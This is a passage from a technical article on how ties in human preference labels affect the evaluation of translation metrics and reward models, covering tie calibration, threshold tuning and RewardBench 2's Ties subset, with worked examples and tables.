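They don't report that anyone did this deliberately, but the same effect distorted the real results. MaTESe's τ_b of 0.281 was higher than Metric-X's 0.270, but MaTESe's score covered only 773 segments, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296.

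Zhao and colleagues counted an undefined correlation as 0 in their study of video reactions, which would close this loophole. Deutsch and colleagues object that doing so would also penalise a metric for tying translations that people had tied. Pairwise accuracy avoids both problems because it counts every pair and treats a matching tie as correct.

### Choosing a threshold by calibration

Pairwise accuracy is itself biased against metrics that rarely tie, such as Metric-X, which tied on 0.7% of the English–German pairs. The correct label is a tie for 53% of those pairs, so a metric that gave every translation the same score would be 53% accurate. A metric that never tied would be only 47% accurate, even if it ranked all the remaining pairs correctly.

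To make the comparison fairer, Deutsch and colleagues give each metric its own tie threshold, a step they call tie calibration. They try each score difference in the data as a possible threshold and keep the one that gives the highest pairwise accuracy.

Suppose the eight pairs with the smallest score differences, in increasing order, are two label ties, a correct preference, two more label ties, a wrong preference and two correct preferences. Raising the threshold past a pair's difference makes that pair a predicted tie, which changes the number of correct outcomes by +1 for a label tie, −1 for a correct preference and 0 for a wrong one. The running total of these changes is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, so the best threshold is just above the fifth difference.

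These are the results for some of the metrics on the English–German data, with each one's rank among 18 in brackets:

| Metric | Tie rate before calibration | τ_b | Strict τ | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 60.5% (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 59.4% (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 58.2% (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 57.3% (6) |
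| GEMBA-GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 0.209 (8) | −0.344 (14) | 54.5% (15) |
| Constant score | 100% | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 53.4% (18) |

The GEMBA metrics use GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to score translations, so they are LLM judges. GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first by τ_b, 15th by strict τ and sixth by calibrated accuracy, with the rest of the evaluation unchanged.

The calibrated figures are also very close together. The best metric is only about 7 points ahead of the constant score, which contains no information about quality. The right baseline for 60.5% is the share of label ties, which any model can match by calling every pair a tie, rather than the 50% expected from guessing on ordinary pairs.

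Calibration can even hide how badly a metric ranks translations. REUSE, another entrant, had a strict τ of −0.134, so it was right on fewer than half the pairs with a human preference. Its calibrated accuracy was still 53.4%, the same as the constant score's, presumably because its best threshold turned nearly every pair into a tie.

Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest reporting ties and rankings separately as well. In the example with 100 pairs, 18 of the model's 34 ties match the label, a precision of 53%. It finds 18 of the 30 label ties, a recall of 60%. It states a preference on 66 pairs and is right on 46 of them, or 70%. These figures show that the model is better at ranking answers than at recognising ties.

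COMET-22, by contrast, recognised ties more reliably than it ranked the other pairs at almost every threshold. Most of the human ties were between error-free translations, and recognising two perfect translations may be easier than deciding which of two flawed ones is worse. In the Chinese–English data, most of the ties that calibration added to Metric-X's output were also between high-scoring translations. A single threshold treats a difference of 0.04 the same everywhere on the scale, so a separate rule for perfect translations might work better.

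### The risk of tuning on the test set

Deutsch and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to compare the metrics. To see how much this matters, they also chose thresholds for one metric, BLEURT-20, on 2021 data and applied them to 2022 data, and vice versa. For English–German, the threshold moved by 0.03 and accuracy changed by about 2% of its value.

For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not carry over from 2021 to 2022. Human scores tied on 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Predicting ties had almost no benefit on the 2021 data, so the best threshold was close to zero, which was far too low for 2022. The best threshold depends partly on how often ties occur in the dataset, which can change even if the metric and the quality of its judgements stay the same.

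They defend the practice by arguing that every metric gets the same advantage. That is reasonable when the goal is to rank metrics. But the resulting accuracy is too optimistic for anyone who has to fix a threshold before seeing the labels, such as a company that wants to send close cases to human reviewers.

On a small benchmark, some of the gain can also be luck. Even if a reward model's score differences had no relation to which pairs people called ties, the best threshold would raise its accuracy on average, because the program picks the threshold with the highest running total. The gain would be about 1 point for the reward model with 30 label ties, 56 correct preferences and 14 wrong ones, and about 5 points with 43 label ties and 43 correct preferences. Luck should matter very little in the English–German data, which has about 120,000 pairs.

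Researchers with a small benchmark can reduce this problem by splitting the benchmark in half. They choose the threshold on one half and measure accuracy on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. All answers to the same prompt should stay in the same half. If the two halves have similar tie rates, this method removes most of the luck, but the threshold may still fail on a dataset whose raters declare ties more or less readily.

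### RewardBench 2's Ties subset

A benchmark doesn't need a threshold to test how a reward model handles equally good answers. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* has 102 prompts, which the researchers wrote by hand with some help from AI models. Each prompt comes with some answers known to be right and others known to be wrong. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are both right.

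The subset applies two tests. First, every right answer must score higher than every wrong one. Second, the lowest-scoring right answer must outscore the highest-scoring wrong one by more than the difference between the highest and lowest scores of the right answers.

Three reward models might score four answers to the rainbow question like this:

| Model | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (wrong) | Gap | Spread | Result |
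|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Passes both tests |
| Second | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | Passes only the first |
| Third | 9.0 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 3.2 | Fails both |

The second model scores the right answers above the wrong ones, but the gap between its scores for "red" and "blue" is much larger than the gap between "blue" and "brown". None of the models gives two answers the same score, and the tests don't require it. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten wouldn't change its results, so the tests work for models with very different scales.

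The benchmark's public scoring code combines the tests as follows:

- 30% for how often the model passes the first test on prompts with several right answers
- 30% for how often it passes on reference prompts, which have only one right answer
- 20% for how often the gap is larger than the spread
- 20% for a harder version of that test, which uses the smaller of two gaps, one from the prompt and one from its matching reference prompt

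An extra term adds or subtracts up to 1 point, depending on the size of the margins. Without that term, a model with pass rates of 80%, 90%, 70% and 60% would score 24 + 27 + 14 + 12, or 77%.

The first test is hard to pass by guessing. With three right answers and three wrong ones, random scores would put all the right answers on top only once in 20 tries. Coarse scales make the second test easier to pass, but they lower a model's score elsewhere. An LLM judge that gives every right answer 10 and every wrong one 1 has a spread of zero and passes easily. If it gives even one wrong answer 10, the gap is zero and it fails both tests.

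### How much the subset changes the ranking

Among the 21 leading models in the 2025 paper, scores on the Ties subset ranged from 67.2% to 90.6%. The subset has only 5% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, but the overall score is a plain average of six categories, so it counts for a sixth. Leaving it out and averaging the other five changes several ranks among the 21, given here in brackets:

| Model | Ties score | Average with Ties | Average without (calculated) |
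|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 (1) | 84.7 (1) |
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B version | 90.6 | 80.5 (3) | 78.5 (5) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 78.4 (6) | 79.5 (3) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 88.3 | 76.1 (11) | 73.6 (16) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 75.5 (13) | 77.1 (7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 (14) | 77.0 (joint 8) |

Researchers often leave this subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because it doesn't fit the study's format, in which a judge compares two answers at a time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* excludes it because the subset has its own scoring rules. An average from either study therefore can't be compared directly with the official leaderboard.

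Even studies that include the subset may score it differently. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) gave a general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, written rules for judging answers. The model's score on the Ties subset rose from 56.86% to 82.35%, the largest gain in any category. These percentages correspond to 58 and 84 prompts out of 102, which suggests that each prompt was scored pass or fail instead of with the official weighted score.

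The overall score in *Auto-Rubric* also seems to be the share of all 1,865 prompts that the model got right, because that calculation reproduces the published starting score of 75.55%. The official method, which averages the category scores, would give 70.9%. The rules raised the published overall score by 6.7 points, 1.4 of which came from the Ties subset. Under the official method, the gain would be 8.5 points, and half of it would come from the Ties subset.

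A prompt can also tell a judge what the subset rewards. In *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), the starting instructions for a *RewardBench 2* judge include a rule to score correct answers close together and keep larger gaps for separating right answers from wrong ones. This is sensible advice for any judge. But a judge that scores well by following the rule may not treat equally good answers alike without it.

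Reward models that output only a number have to learn this from their training data. The researchers behind *RewardBench 2* trained models on two collections of human or AI preferences, separately and together. These are the scores on the Ties subset, for the best model overall from each combination:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
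| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Using both collections helped every time, but the gain was 25 points for the Qwen model and only 3 for the Tulu model. With 102 prompts, a simple pass rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Chance could explain the Tulu result but probably not the Qwen one. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

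It is less clear that a high score on the subset makes a reward model more useful. Across 113 reward models, the overall *RewardBench 2* score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-N selection, but the correlation was weaker for the Ties subset. *RewardBench 2* attributes this to its practical tests, which don't use the skill the subset measures. That seems right, since preferring "red" to "green" does no harm when both are correct and the program returns only one answer.

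The second test is meant to protect variety among correct answers during training, because a reward model that strongly prefers "red" would push a language model to answer "red" every time. The paper's training experiments measured average scores on nine tasks rather than variety, so they can't show whether the subset predicts how varied a trained model's answers will be.

### What people mean by a tie

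How much it matters to miss a tie depends on why the correct label is a tie. The clearest case is when the two items are truly equal, as in the 64 control pairs where Li and colleagues showed the same clip twice. A reward model that scores each clip separately, with no randomness, will always give both the same score, so we learn little about it from these pairs. They are still a good check on human raters and on judges that compare two items at once.

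More often, the two answers differ, but the rater either has no preference or misses the difference. In these cases, a small gap between the model's scores is harmless and may even be right. Deutsch and colleagues trust the ties in recent translation data more than older ones because expert translators have replaced crowd workers, whose scores were less reliable.

Some label ties come only from arithmetic. When human scores are based on error counts, two translations with one minor error each can tie even if most readers would find one of the errors more annoying. Li and colleagues had raters judge visual quality, motion and match to the prompt separately, then summed the three judgments to get the overall preference. If one clip had better visuals, the other had better motion, and both matched the prompt equally well, they would tie overall even though the raters had seen two clear differences.

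Disagreement between raters can also produce a tie. If five of ten raters prefer one answer and five prefer the other, a majority vote gives the same label as if all ten had pressed "tie". A developer might want to treat these cases differently. In the first case, for example, they might train separate reward models for two groups with different tastes.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats each label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first answer. "Better" counts as 1, "same as" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0. The paper proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

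A single tie label need not mean that opinion is evenly divided. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A if they had to choose. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose "same as", counting each tie as 0.5 gives an average label of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matches the true share. The method assumes only that this average is correct.

Half-win counting depends on the same assumption, and it fails in the same way when hurried raters choose "same as" regardless of which answer is better. The reward model then learns too small a difference between the answers, and dropping the ties works better.

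In training, a label of 0.5 pulls the two answers' scores together, as a tie does with two Elo ratings, but developers usually discard such labels. Llama 3's developers, for example, collected four levels of preference but trained only on "significantly better" and "better", as Liu and colleagues note. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, including a certain proportion of tied pairs improved the reward model without increasing the total number of training pairs. Tied labels therefore seem to contain useful information, at least in moderate amounts.

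Benchmarks could keep more of this information by publishing every rater's vote instead of one label per pair. Researchers could then compare the model's predicted probability with the share of raters who preferred each answer. If five of ten raters preferred A and the model gave A a 55% chance, its prediction would be close, but three-way accuracy without a threshold would count it as an error.
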